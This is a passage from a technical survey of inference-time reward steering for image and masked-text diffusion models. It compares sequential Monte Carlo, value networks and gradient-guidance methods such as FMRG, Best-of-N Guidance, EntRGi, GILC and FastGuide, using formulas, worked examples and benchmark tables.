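Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compared K = 4 with K = 16 while steering a small masked model toward toxic text. This is a common test because such text is rare, making up only 0.3 percent of the base model's outputs here. The reward was the log of a classifier's probability that the text is toxic, with α = 0.1, so exp(r/α) is that probability raised to the tenth power. A completion rated at 50 percent counts about a thousandth as much as one rated at 100 percent. Even sixteen draws will usually miss a toxic completion this rare.

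The table shows the share of outputs that were toxic according to the classifier used for steering and according to a second classifier that the sampler never used. Nested SMC tries several next states for each particle (eight in these rows), and the fully adapted version also uses them to decide which particles to copy.

| Particles | Sampler | Steering classifier, K = 4 | K = 16 | Second classifier, K = 4 | K = 16 |
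|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Plain SMC | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Nested SMC | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Fully adapted | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Plain SMC | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 8 | Nested SMC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 8 | Fully adapted | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Each share comes from about 150 texts, so a single difference of 0.05 could be due to chance. But the share measured by the steering classifier rose in all ten configurations tested, by an average of 0.09 with four particles and 0.06 with eight. The share measured by the second classifier rose in nine of the ten.

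Doubling the number of particles helped more, but it also doubles the number of network passes. The extra compute for a larger K is harder to judge, because Yadala Chanchu and colleagues match compute by network passes and assume that reward evaluations take little compute. With eight particles, eight candidates each and K = 16, the sampler must score 1,024 completions at every step. The base model has only 12 transformer blocks, so a transformer reward model may not take much less compute to run. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) likewise sets the number of completions separately from the number of particles.

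### Rollouts, and rewards that one token can ruin

Rollouts remove the factorisation error if they use the same unmasking rule and step count as the base model. They take as much compute as they do for images. At one token per step, ten rollouts of a half-masked 256-token text take 1,280 passes through the model.

Filling the blanks over a few steps is a compromise. In *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain*, Phunyaphibarn and Sung (2026) use a sampler that repeatedly adds noise to a finished molecule and regenerates it, which requires good completions of partly noised molecules. One-step completions were too inaccurate, so they used several steps. In a model that uses random tokens as noise, five steps gave the same average drug-likeness as twenty, 0.917. Total compute was fixed, so twenty-step completions allowed fewer attempts, but five steps seem to be enough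 for that reward.

Their experiments also show how badly one-step estimates can fail. They write molecules as strings of characters in a notation called SMILES. Changing one character can make the string invalid and reduce its reward to zero, so a partly masked molecule may score zero because of one wrong guess in the completion, even if the base model would usually finish it correctly.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that any choice of intermediate rewards gives the right distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles, because the weights along each path still multiply to exp(r/α) for the finished output. With only a few particles, the sampler may drop a good molecule early and be unable to recover it.

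Phunyaphibarn and Sung gave all the methods the same number of network passes. In a test that rewarded molecules with many rings, a masked model averaged 2.76 rings without steering, 2.80 with SMC and 2.85 with a method that chooses among candidates at each step. Best-of-N, which scores only finished molecules, averaged 5.48. On a DNA reward, SMC did better than best-of-N, scoring 3.09 against 1.84. But with another masked model, SMC scored only 0.39 on the DNA test, barely above the unsteered 0.37. Poor predictions from the base model can therefore spoil the estimates as easily as a sensitive reward can.

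### A classifier over the possible rewards

Madhow and colleagues trained a value network for LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter masked model. The prompt asks for a story of exactly three sentences whose first words start with A, B and C. The reward is a third of a point for each correct letter, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The network is a small version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 82 million parameters. It takes the partly masked story and the time t, and outputs a probability for each of the four rewards. The estimated soft value is then

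$$\hat v_t(x_t)=\alpha\log\sum_{c\in\{0,\frac13,\frac23,1\}}P(r=c\mid x_t,t)\,e^{c/\alpha}$$

The training data are 5,000 stories generated by LLaDA, with their intermediate states. Each state's label is the final reward of its story, so the network learns from the base model's real completions and avoids the factorisation error.

A network that predicts the whole distribution of rewards can also be used at any temperature α without retraining. In the two-token example, a perfect classifier would assign "A, mask" a probability of 0.8 for the reward 0 and 0.2 for the reward log 9. The formula then gives an exponentiated value of 2.6 at α = 1, 1.4 at α = 2 and 17 at α = 0.5. A network trained to predict exp(r/α) would need retraining for each new α.

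The story task is favourable because it has only four possible rewards and because LLaDA writes a perfect story about half the time without steering, so the training set contains thousands of them. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it would contain about five. For a test with many prompts and a neural reward model, Madhow and colleagues dropped the classifier and trained the network with squared error to predict a standardised reward, which is the raw reward minus the prompt's average, divided by the prompt's standard deviation σ. This brings back the bias of the mean reward. It also changes the target, since a temperature of α on the standardised scale is a temperature of ασ on the original one, and σ differs between prompts.

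Madhow and colleagues name the quality of the guidance signal as the main limit of their method, and expect a larger value model and more data to reduce the noise in its predictions. They also bound the damage from a bad value estimate. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution that results from taking exact guided steps with $\hat v_t$ in place of $v_t$, and let B be a bound on the size of r/α. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p^\star)\le\frac{e^{2B}}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{\hat v_t(x_t)-v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)^2\right]}$$

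Subtracting 1/2 from the story reward leaves the target unchanged and allows B = 1/(2α). The factor in front of the root is then 3.7 at α = 0.5, but 11,000 at α = 0.1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so at α = 0.1 the bound is informative only if the root is below about 0.0001. A network trained on 5,000 stories is unlikely to be that accurate. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be far smaller.

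### Rewards decided late

Madhow and colleagues chose the story task partly because its reward can change at any time. LLaDA may place the first full stop in the last step, and that one token determines where the sentences begin. When they plotted the estimated values of stories that ended with different rewards, the curves crossed during generation, so the story with the highest estimated value partway through did not always end with the highest reward.

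Sometimes the reward is already certain, and only the estimator makes it look uncertain. Suppose a story needs exactly one more full stop, and the base model always puts it in one of four remaining blanks, with equal probability, and fills the other three with ordinary words. Let the reward be 1 for the right number of sentences and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, the exact exponentiated value is $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If each blank's most likely token is a word, filling every blank with its most likely token produces no full stop and gives an estimate of 1. Drawing each blank's token independently produces exactly one full stop only 42 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 3.7. Rollouts or a well-trained classifier would give 7.4.

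In other cases the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one blank is left and it is a full stop with probability 0.4. The exact value is 3.6, while the likeliest-token estimate is still 1. If the probability were 0.6, the exact value would be 4.8 and the estimate would jump to 7.4. A sampler using that estimate would give too much weight to a small difference between two stories.

Even a perfect estimator cannot remove this uncertainty. If the reward depends mostly on the last few tokens to be unmasked, then earlier states have similar soft values, and estimation errors outweigh the real differences, as in the first steps of image generation. A sampler that copies and drops particles because of these errors loses variety, and may have few distinct texts left when it reaches those last tokens.

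Yadala Chanchu and colleagues found that steering weakened when the reward depended on a longer stretch of text. With eight particles, plain SMC made 57 percent of outputs toxic when the classifier scored the last 50 tokens, but only 29 percent when it scored the last 300. The rate for nested SMC fell from 70 to 30 percent. They attribute the drop partly to noisier early estimates, though toxicity is also harder to sustain over a longer passage. The rate for the fully adapted version fell less, from 68 to 47 percent.

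## Steering each step with reward gradients

Gradient guidance uses the estimated soft value to steer each denoising step. It computes which small change to the current state would raise the value fastest, then adds that change to the step. It needs only one sample at a time and never lists the possible next states. This suits images, which are continuous, but tokens are discrete, so text needs a substitute for the gradient.

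### The exact correction for images

The exact guided steps tilt every path from noise to image by exp(r/α). Adding up the tilted paths that pass through a noisy image $x_t$ gives the density of noisy images under perfect steering:

$$p^\star_t(x_t)=\frac{p_t(x_t)\,\exp(v_t(x_t)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes Z:

$$\nabla\log p^\star_t(x_t)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla v_t(x_t)$$

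The correction to the score is therefore the gradient of the soft value divided by α. Tweedie's formula turns it into a correction to the one-step prediction:

$$\hat x_0^\star(x_t)=\hat x_0(x_t)+\frac{1-\bar\gamma_t}{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}}\cdot\frac{\nabla v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}$$

The sampler puts this prediction into the ordinary reverse step and changes nothing else. With small enough steps, its outputs follow the target distribution.

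Suppose again that the image is a single number, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that the reward is 2x with α = 1. The base model's prediction is tanh(u), where $u=\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,x_t/(1-\bar\gamma_t)$. Because the reward is linear, the steered prediction is the base prediction at a shifted input, tanh(u + 2). At u = 0, where the base model gives −1 and +1 equal probability, steering should move the prediction from 0 to 0.96.

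### Differentiating the reward at the posterior mean

The usual shortcut replaces the soft value with the plug-in estimate, the reward of the one-step prediction, and differentiates that:

$$\nabla v_t(x_t)\approx J^\top\,\nabla r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

Here J is the Jacobian of the denoiser, which measures how much each predicted pixel changes with each pixel of $x_t$. Chung and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) for restoring damaged images, with the log-likelihood of the measurements as the reward. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) describes current reward guidance as the same update with a preference model in place of that log-likelihood.

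The shortcut is subject to the errors of scoring a posterior mean, and differentiating adds another problem. In the two-point example, the correction is the slope of the reward times the variance of the possible endings.

| u | Base prediction | Exact steered prediction | Plug-in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.995 | 1.60 |

At u = 0, the plug-in gradient moves the prediction to 2, twice as far out as any image the base model can produce. At u = −1, where the base model gives a fairly high probability to the low-reward image, the correction is about half as large as it should be.

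Practitioners therefore multiply the gradient by a guidance scale, which they tune until the images look good. No constant scale works in this example, because the gradient must be multiplied by 0.48 at u = 0 and by 1.8 at u = −1.

### The guidance scale and the temperature

It is tempting to read a guidance scale w as a change of temperature from α to α/w. The two differ even when the soft value is exact. Scaling uses the first of these expressions, and the target at temperature α/w requires the second:

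$$w\,\nabla\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,x_t\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla\log\mathbb E\big[e^{w\,r(x_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

They agree when $x_t$ already determines the reward, as it nearly does late in generation. In the two-point example at u = 0, doubling the exact correction gives a prediction of 1.93, while the exact prediction at half the temperature is 0.999.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance toward one class does not sample the intended tilted distribution for mixtures of Gaussians or mixtures of distributions with bounded support. As the guidance scale grows, samples concentrate near the edge of the region that the class occupies. If the score has any error, a large enough scale pushes samples out of that region, which is consistent with the distorted images seen at high settings. Moitra and colleagues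 cite this result as a reason to distinguish guidance from sampling the tilted distribution.

According to the review in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Bradley and Nakkiran showed that guidance produces different distributions depending on whether the sampler adds fresh noise, and that neither is the intended one. An analysis of two clusters found that samples overshoot the correct mean and vary too little, though both errors vanish as the dimension grows. In the masked diffusion examples in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampled distribution also differs from the tilted one at every positive guidance strength, slightly at low strength and substantially at high strength.

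### The cost of the backward pass

The backward pass for the plug-in gradient is slow, and it uses a lot of memory because the program must store the intermediate results of every network the pass goes through.

RadAG avoids most of the backpropagation through the denoiser by carrying the reward gradient back only to the attention logits of one late transformer block. These logits are the raw scores that determine how strongly each part of the image draws on every other part. Jeon and Kim found that the reward depends mostly on the logits that link parts of the same object. RadAG shifts that block's logits in the direction that lowers the reward and reruns the remaining blocks, which yields a deliberately worse prediction. The sampler then moves away from that prediction, much as classifier-free guidance moves away from the unprompted one.

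This makes the backward pass through the denoiser more than six times faster than in DPS. On two FLUX.2-klein models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, RadAG reached the highest reward of the methods compared and took 30 to 65 percent less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based ones. Jeon and Kim prove that a small enough shift raises the reward of the one-step prediction, but they have no similar guarantee about the distribution of the finished images.

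### Flow Map Reward Guidance

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, give up the target distribution and ask a different question. Given one deterministic path from noise to image, what is the smallest push that earns a high reward? Writing $u_t$ for the push at time t, their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\int\|u_t\|^2\,dt-r(x_0)$$

The exact solution depends on where the pushed path will end, which is unknown until the sampler gets there. FMRG uses the end of the unpushed path instead. A distilled flow map supplies this endpoint $X(x_t)$ in one pass, and the push becomes

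$$u_t=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla X(x_t)^\top\,\nabla r\big(X(x_t)\big)$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this is nearly optimal when the push is weak. At any strength, it is also the best choice if each push is chosen as if no more will follow. Replacing the flow map with a single large step in the same formula gives DPS. With the flow map, the reward model scores a sharp image instead of the blurry average used in DPS.

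At each step, FMRG uses the flow map to jump forward and then takes one or more gradient steps. The FMRG-J version backpropagates through the flow map, whose Jacobian suppresses changes that would take the image away from what the base model produces. The FMRG-E version drops the Jacobian to save memory. FMRG-E works well for restoring damaged images, but with neural rewards it tends to raise the score by adding artefacts.

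FMRG's push makes samples less diverse. Huang and colleagues derive its exact output distribution for a Gaussian base distribution and a quadratic reward. For example, in one dimension, with a reward of $-(x-a)^2$, a base variance of 1 and a base mean one unit away from a, the target distribution at α = 1 has a variance of 0.33 and an average reward of −0.44. FMRG's output has a variance of 0.002 and an average reward of −0.004, so its samples score high but are nearly identical. Even at α = 10, where steering is weak, its variance is 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the target.

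With human-preference rewards, steering with reward gradients through the end of sampling degraded the images. The remedy is to steer only the early steps and let the base model finish. Stopping after the first quarter of the path improved results at every compute budget.

In the main test, the reward combined four models of human preference and prompt matching. GenEval scored the results using object detectors separate from the reward models. All the steered methods ran on the same distilled version of FLUX.1-dev.

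| Method | GenEval | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Flow map, no steering | 0.668 | 8 |
| Best-of-N | 0.758 | 128 |
| Flow map trajectory tilting (many particles) | 0.771 | 1,400 |
| FMRG-J | 0.770 | 20 |
| FMRG-J | 0.800 | 100 |

FMRG-J matches the particle method's result with 20 evaluations instead of 1,400. Evaluation counts somewhat understate how much compute FMRG-J uses compared with best-of-N, because only FMRG-J also backpropagates through the network. The result is still good evidence that gradients find better-composed images quickly. GenEval does not measure whether the images are as varied as the target distribution requires.

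### Best-of-N Guidance

A sampler can also estimate the exact correction without differentiating anything. Rearranging the formula for the steered prediction gives

$$\frac{\nabla v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}}{1-\bar\gamma_t}\Big(\hat x_0^\star(x_t)-\hat x_0(x_t)\Big)$$

and $\hat x_0^\star$ is an average of the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, weighted by exp(r/α). Any method that can draw and score such images can estimate the difference. An earlier method, LiDAR, generates a set of quick look-ahead images in advance and reweights them for each noisy state.

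Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, use images that the sampler has already computed. The method denoises N images together. At each guided step it scores their one-step predictions, finds the best one and moves every other prediction toward it:

$$\hat x_0^{\,i}\ \leftarrow\ \hat x_0^{\,i}+s\,\big(\hat x_0^{\,\text{best}}-\hat x_0^{\,i}\big)$$

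where s is the guidance scale. The leading image continues as in the base model. The method needs N extra reward evaluations per guided step, but no backward pass and no extra pass through the denoiser.

Kim and colleagues prove that the weighted average becomes this as α approaches zero with a fixed set of candidates. At a moderate α, the weights depend on both the reward and how likely each candidate is given $x_t$, so very unlikely candidates count for little. In the limit, only the reward matters, and the method may pull an image toward a layout that is very unlikely given $x_t$.

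Their comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. It also covers two methods that backpropagate, Universal Guidance (a relative of DPS) and DATE (which adjusts the prompt embedding). The scores are averages over four images per prompt, and the time is the total for generating all four on one A100 GPU.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
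|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.001 | 0.426 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.355 | 58.4 | 28.2 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.438 | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.478 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.511 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Universal Guidance raised the reward, but it took eight times as long as the base model and made the images match their prompts less well. Best-of-N Guidance improved both the reward and the prompt match, and took 14 percent more time.

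The advantage is smaller when the user keeps only the best image. Best-of-N Guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with plain best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo, but many margins were narrow. On the larger SDXL model with a 50-step sampler, its GenEval scores were slightly below those of plain best-of-N at every N tested. With HPSv2 as the reward, the average over four images rose from 0.263 to 0.276, while the best of the four only rose from 0.287 to 0.288, because the method pulls the group toward its highest-scoring image and so improves the others more. The method also needs a suitable range of steps for each base model, because early previews are too noisy and the layout is fixed later on.

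### Getting a gradient through a token

Text poses a more basic problem than accuracy, because the reward model receives only the drawn tokens. If the probability of "Star" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the draw usually stays the same and so does the reward. Rarely, the draw changes and the reward jumps. If the random numbers used for sampling are held fixed, the derivative of the reward with respect to the probabilities is therefore zero almost everywhere.

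All three standard repairs pretend that the reward model received a smooth mixture. Let $q_k$ be the probability of token k at one blank and $E_k$ its embedding in the reward model. Define

$$e_{\text{soft}}=\sum_k q_k E_k,\qquad e_{\text{hard}}=E_x\ \text{ with } x\sim q$$

The gradient for $q_k$ is then the inner product of $E_k$ with $\partial r/\partial e$, the reward's sensitivity to its input at that position. The repairs differ in the input e at which they measure this sensitivity. The expected-embedding method uses $e_{\text{soft}}$. APS, which Rout and colleagues published in 2025, uses $e_{\text{hard}}$ and is an example of the straight-through estimator. EntRGi, the method of Tejaswi and colleagues, uses a blend:

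$$e=(1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}}+w\,e_{\text{hard}},\qquad w=\frac{H(q)}{\log K}$$

H(q) is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when one token has all the probability and log K when all K tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

Tejaswi and colleagues define two errors, one for each way the gradient can go wrong. The vocabulary error, $\min_k\|e-E_k\|$, is the distance from the input to the nearest real token. The approximation error, $\|e-e_{\text{soft}}\|$, is the distance between the point where the method measures the gradient and the point where the gradient is applied.

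For example, suppose the vocabulary has 60,000 tokens, so log K is 11, and their embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In the first row below, assume the sampler draws the more likely token.

| Prediction at the blank | w | Expected embedding: vocabulary error | APS: approximation error | EntRGi: vocabulary error | EntRGi: approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% one token, 5% another | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
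| 1,000 tokens, equally likely | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Two tokens, equally likely | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

When entropy is low, the average is very close to a real token, so any of the methods works, and EntRGi gives nearly all the weight to the average. When entropy is high, the average is far from every token, and EntRGi shifts most of the weight to the sampled token.

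EntRGi's two errors add up to the same total as the single error of either other method, so the blend only changes how that total is divided. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that EntRGi improves on APS at every entropy, assuming the reward model stays reliable near real tokens. That argument looks weak in the last row. An even split between "Harry" and "Star" is very uncertain in the ordinary sense, but its entropy is small compared with log K, so EntRGi gives the reward model something close to the midpoint of the two words' embeddings.

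### Results on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B

At each denoising step, EntRGi runs the masked model once, takes three gradient steps on the logits (the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities) and then fills the positions that have the lowest entropy. Tejaswi and colleagues tested it on chat prompts from three benchmarks, with two Skywork reward models. The table gives the highest reward among four answers per prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The reward scale is arbitrary and differs between the models.

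| Model and benchmark | Best-of-4 | Expected embedding | APS | EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Reward-Bench-2 | 2.99 | 3.95 | 3.62 | 3.91 |
| Dream-7B, JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| Dream-7B, RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.45 | 5.11 | 5.70 |
| LLaDA-8B, Reward-Bench-2 | 5.34 | 5.95 | 6.32 | 6.40 |
| LLaDA-8B, JudgeBench | 5.92 | 6.45 | 6.33 | 6.51 |
| LLaDA-8B, RM-Bench | 9.05 | 9.52 | 9.19 | 9.74 |

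EntRGi leads in five of the six rows, but its margins over the better of the other two gradient methods are mostly within the reported uncertainty. The simple average does surprisingly well, given that the reward model was never trained on such inputs.

The LLaDA rows show a harder test because 45 percent of LLaDA's tokens are missing from this reward model's vocabulary. EntRGi gives those tokens an embedding of zero, so they receive no gradient. With a second reward model that lacks 55 percent of LLaDA's tokens, EntRGi again came first on all three benchmarks.

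EntRGi's lead over best-of-4 depends heavily on the sampling temperature. With Dream on Reward-Bench-2, EntRGi scored 3.07 at temperature 0.1 and best-of-4 scored 0.18, a gap of 2.9. The four unguided answers scored similarly at this temperature, and the best beat their average by only 0.13, so picking the best one helped little. At 0.7, the unguided answers vary more and the gap shrinks to 0.9.

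More gradient steps can do harm. The score from LMUnit, a separate judge model, collapsed with more than four gradient steps per denoising step. On Reward-Bench-2, the reward kept rising up to five gradient steps.

### Correcting the token logits

GILC, the method of *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, starts from the exact guided step, which needs a sum over every possible next text. It approximates the soft value as linear in the tokens. This makes the soft value a sum over positions and its exponential a product over positions, so the sum over texts splits into one small sum per blank.

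The gradient that this requires has three factors: how the reward responds to the completed tokens, how those tokens respond to the model's logits, and how the logits respond to the partly masked input. The last factor is the Jacobian of the masked model. In a DNA model, its largest singular value was 10,000 to 100,000 times the smallest, so small errors in the gradient could swamp the signal. GILC drops this factor, which also removes the backward pass through the model. With η for the logits and g for the remaining gradient, averaged over a few sampled completions, the corrected prediction is

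$$\hat p^{\,\star}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\eta+\frac{g}{\alpha}\right)$$

and the ordinary unmasking step follows.

Adding the reward gradient to the logits can give a result far from the exact step. In the two-token example, "A, mask" becomes AA with probability 0.8 and AB with probability 0.2. AA has reward 0 and AB has reward log 9, or 2.20. With α = 1, the exact step adds 2.20 to the logit of B and raises its probability to 0.69. The gradient of the average reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.20 = 0.35 for the logit of B and −0.35 for that of A, so adding it raises the probability of B only to 0.34. The gradient multiplies each token's advantage over the average by the token's own probability, so for the same advantage, a less likely token gets a smaller increase in its logit. Multiplying the gradient by a guidance scale of 3.1 would match the exact step here, but if B had started at 0.05, the scale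 would have to be 10.5.

With a tuned scale, the method works well. On a DNA task, a reward model not used for steering predicted an average gene activity of 7.04 for GILC's sequences, compared with 0.17 for the base model and 5.61 for DRAKES, which fine-tunes the weights. GILC needed one pass of the masked model and five reward evaluations per step, while the search methods needed 20 of each. When Kim reran GILC for the VGAS paper, the DNA score fell to 6.21, still above fine-tuning, but the share of successful designs on a protein task fell from 82.4 to 67.5 percent, below the 78.6 percent for fine-tuning.

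GILC also has a version for rewards without gradients. It draws several completions, scores them, and raises the logits of tokens that appear in the better ones. To reduce noise, it subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Because of this division, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the correction unchanged, even though it makes the target distribution much more sharply tilted.

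### The variance reductions in VGAS

VGAS keeps GILC's correction and reduces the variance of the estimate of g. For differentiable rewards, GILC draws a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the largest, then computes the derivative from a smoothed version of that draw. Many other noise values would have selected the same token but given different derivatives, so VGAS averages the derivatives over several of these values, a technique called Gumbel–Rao. The average has the same expected value, its variance is never higher, and it requires no further passes through the masked model or the reward model.

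For rewards without gradients, VGAS compares each completion with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

If four completions score 0, 0, 0 and 2.2, the last has an advantage of 2.2 and the others each have an advantage of −0.73. VGAS does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction keeps the scale of the reward.

These changes bring modest gains on their own. Gumbel–Rao raised the DNA score from 6.21 to 6.35 and predicted protein stability from 0.64 to 0.70. Kim added the leave-one-out average after the selection steps, which provide most of VGAS's improvement, and it raised the DNA score from 6.61 to 6.96 and predicted stability from 1.04 to 1.12. Kim did not test either change on text.

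Kim also explains why the correction should be added to the logits rather than used to reweight the whole unmasking step, where "stay masked" is an option alongside the tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so the gradient determines the correction only up to such a constant. In the logits, the constant cancels and the base model's unmasking schedule is unchanged. In the reweighted step, the constant changes the chance that a blank is filled. If that chance is 10 percent, adding 3 to the correction for every token raises it to 69 percent.

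### Guidance makes parallel tokens clash

Corrections to separate blanks cannot coordinate the tokens that a masked model draws together. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, measured how much guidance aggravates this. They let Dream-7B write answers one token at a time without guidance. At each step they looked at the two positions where the model was most confident and asked which tokens it would have placed there together, with and without EntRGi's correction. For proposed tokens a and b, they computed

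$$\log p(b\mid a)-\log p(b)$$

and counted the pair as incompatible if the result was below −1. With natural logarithms, this means that placing a cuts the probability of b to less than 37 percent of what it was. Guidance raised the average number of incompatible pairs per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one from 58 to 90 percent.

Filling one token at a time avoids the clashes but is slow, because each new token requires another pass through the masked model and another backward pass through the reward model. Thaker and colleagues found that only the masked model's pass has to be repeated for every token. Quality barely fell when they reused a guidance vector for a group of tokens and recomputed the masked model's logits after each one. It fell considerably when they reused the logits, even when they recomputed the guidance. At the confident positions, which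 the sampler fills first, old and new guidance lead to nearly the same token probabilities.

FastGuide therefore computes the guidance once for eight candidate positions and fills them one by one. Before filling each position, it updates the model's prediction by recomputing only a few positions around the last token filled and the next one to fill. If the top token's probability is then below 0.5, the position stays masked until a later round. The table gives results on JudgeBench. The reward is the highest among four answers, the judge is LMUnit, with scores from 1 to 5, and the time is per answer.

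| Method | Dream-7B: reward | Judge | Seconds | LLaDA-8B: reward | Judge | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, one token per step | 1.52 | 3.97 | 10.8 | 2.65 | 4.05 | 11.8 |
| Guidance, one token per step | 2.53 | 4.05 | 37.3 | 3.23 | 4.08 | 45.3 |
| Guidance, several tokens per step | 0.38 | 3.64 | 9.7 | 1.54 | 3.78 | 11.8 |
| FastGuide | 2.08 | 4.02 | 9.6 | 2.76 | 4.03 | 10.3 |

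FastGuide was 4.4 times faster than one-token guidance on LLaDA-8B here, and at least 2.8 times faster on every benchmark and model. Plain parallel filling took about the same time as FastGuide but lost more reward than guidance had added. Clashes do the most damage in mathematics and code, where one wrong token makes the rest wrong. On a problem about the length of a line segment, another parallel method correctly answered 10 without guidance, but with guidance it wrote 5² instead of 8² and answered 6.

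Gradient guidance looks weaker when compared with unguided sampling. One-token guidance takes 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-4, which draws four unguided answers and keeps the best. In the same time, a user could draw about 16 unguided answers, but the published comparisons stop at four. FastGuide removes most of the extra time and still scores 0.1 to 0.65 higher than best-of-4 on the reward. However, the separate judge rates FastGuide and best-of-4 within 0.05 points of each other on all three benchmarks for both models.

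## Weighting and resampling many candidates

Gradient guidance steers each sample separately and has no later step to correct errors in the guidance. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates N samples, called particles, in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. With infinitely many particles, its samples follow the target distribution exactly, even if the value estimates are poor. Real runs use perhaps 4 to 64 particles, so most of the research concerns how SMC behaves with so few.

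### The procedure

All particles start from random noise or from fully masked text. The sampler then repeats three operations at every step.

1. Propagate each particle by drawing $x_{t-1}$ from a proposal $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$. The simplest proposal is the base model's own reverse step.
2. Weight each particle by the change in its estimated value:

$$w_{t-1}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-\hat v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

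3. Resample by drawing N particles with replacement from the current ones, each with probability proportional to its weight.

The ratio p/q is the proposal correction. It equals 1 when the base model is used as the proposal, and this version of the method is called bootstrap SMC. At the last step, the reward replaces the estimate $\hat v_0$. The function $\exp(\hat v_t/\alpha)$ is the twisting function, and it can come from any of the estimators described earlier or from a network trained over several rounds of sampling.

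To see why errors in the estimates don't matter in the limit, multiply the weights along one path:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_{t-1}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)-\hat v_T(x_T)}{\alpha}\right)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

The intermediate estimates cancel, as the exact soft values do in the guided steps, but the initial estimate $\hat v_T$ remains. For masked text, it is the same for all particles, so it doesn't affect their relative weights. For images, the sampler cancels it by also weighting the starting noise by $\exp(\hat v_T(x_T)/\alpha)$. The proposal generates each path with probability q, so after weighting, the path counts in proportion to its base probability times $\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$, which gives the tilted path distribution derived at the start.

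The cancellation also works for noisy estimates, as long as the sampler stores each estimate and uses the same number in both weights. If it estimates the value of $x_t$ again for the second weight, the two random errors no longer cancel.

### One round with four particles

In the two-token example with α = 1, exact soft values and the base model as the proposal, the exponentiated value is 1.8 for the fully masked text, 2.6 for "A, mask" and 1 for "B, mask". If two of the four particles reveal A as the first token and two reveal B, the weights are 2.6/1.8 = 1.44 for each particle that revealed A and 1/1.8 = 0.56 for each that revealed B.

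Each A has 36.1 percent of the total weight and each B has 13.9 percent. Resampling draws four new particles with these probabilities, so on average 2.9 of them, or 72 percent, begin with A, as the exact guided step requires.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 16/4.79 = 3.3.

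Suppose the draw leaves three particles at A and one at B. When the second token appears, each A becomes AB with probability 0.2. If exactly one A becomes AB and the B becomes BB, the weights are 3.46 for AB, 0.38 for each of the two AAs and 1 for BB, and the effective sample size falls to 2.1. There is a 51 percent chance that none of the three As becomes AB, in which case no weighting can produce it.

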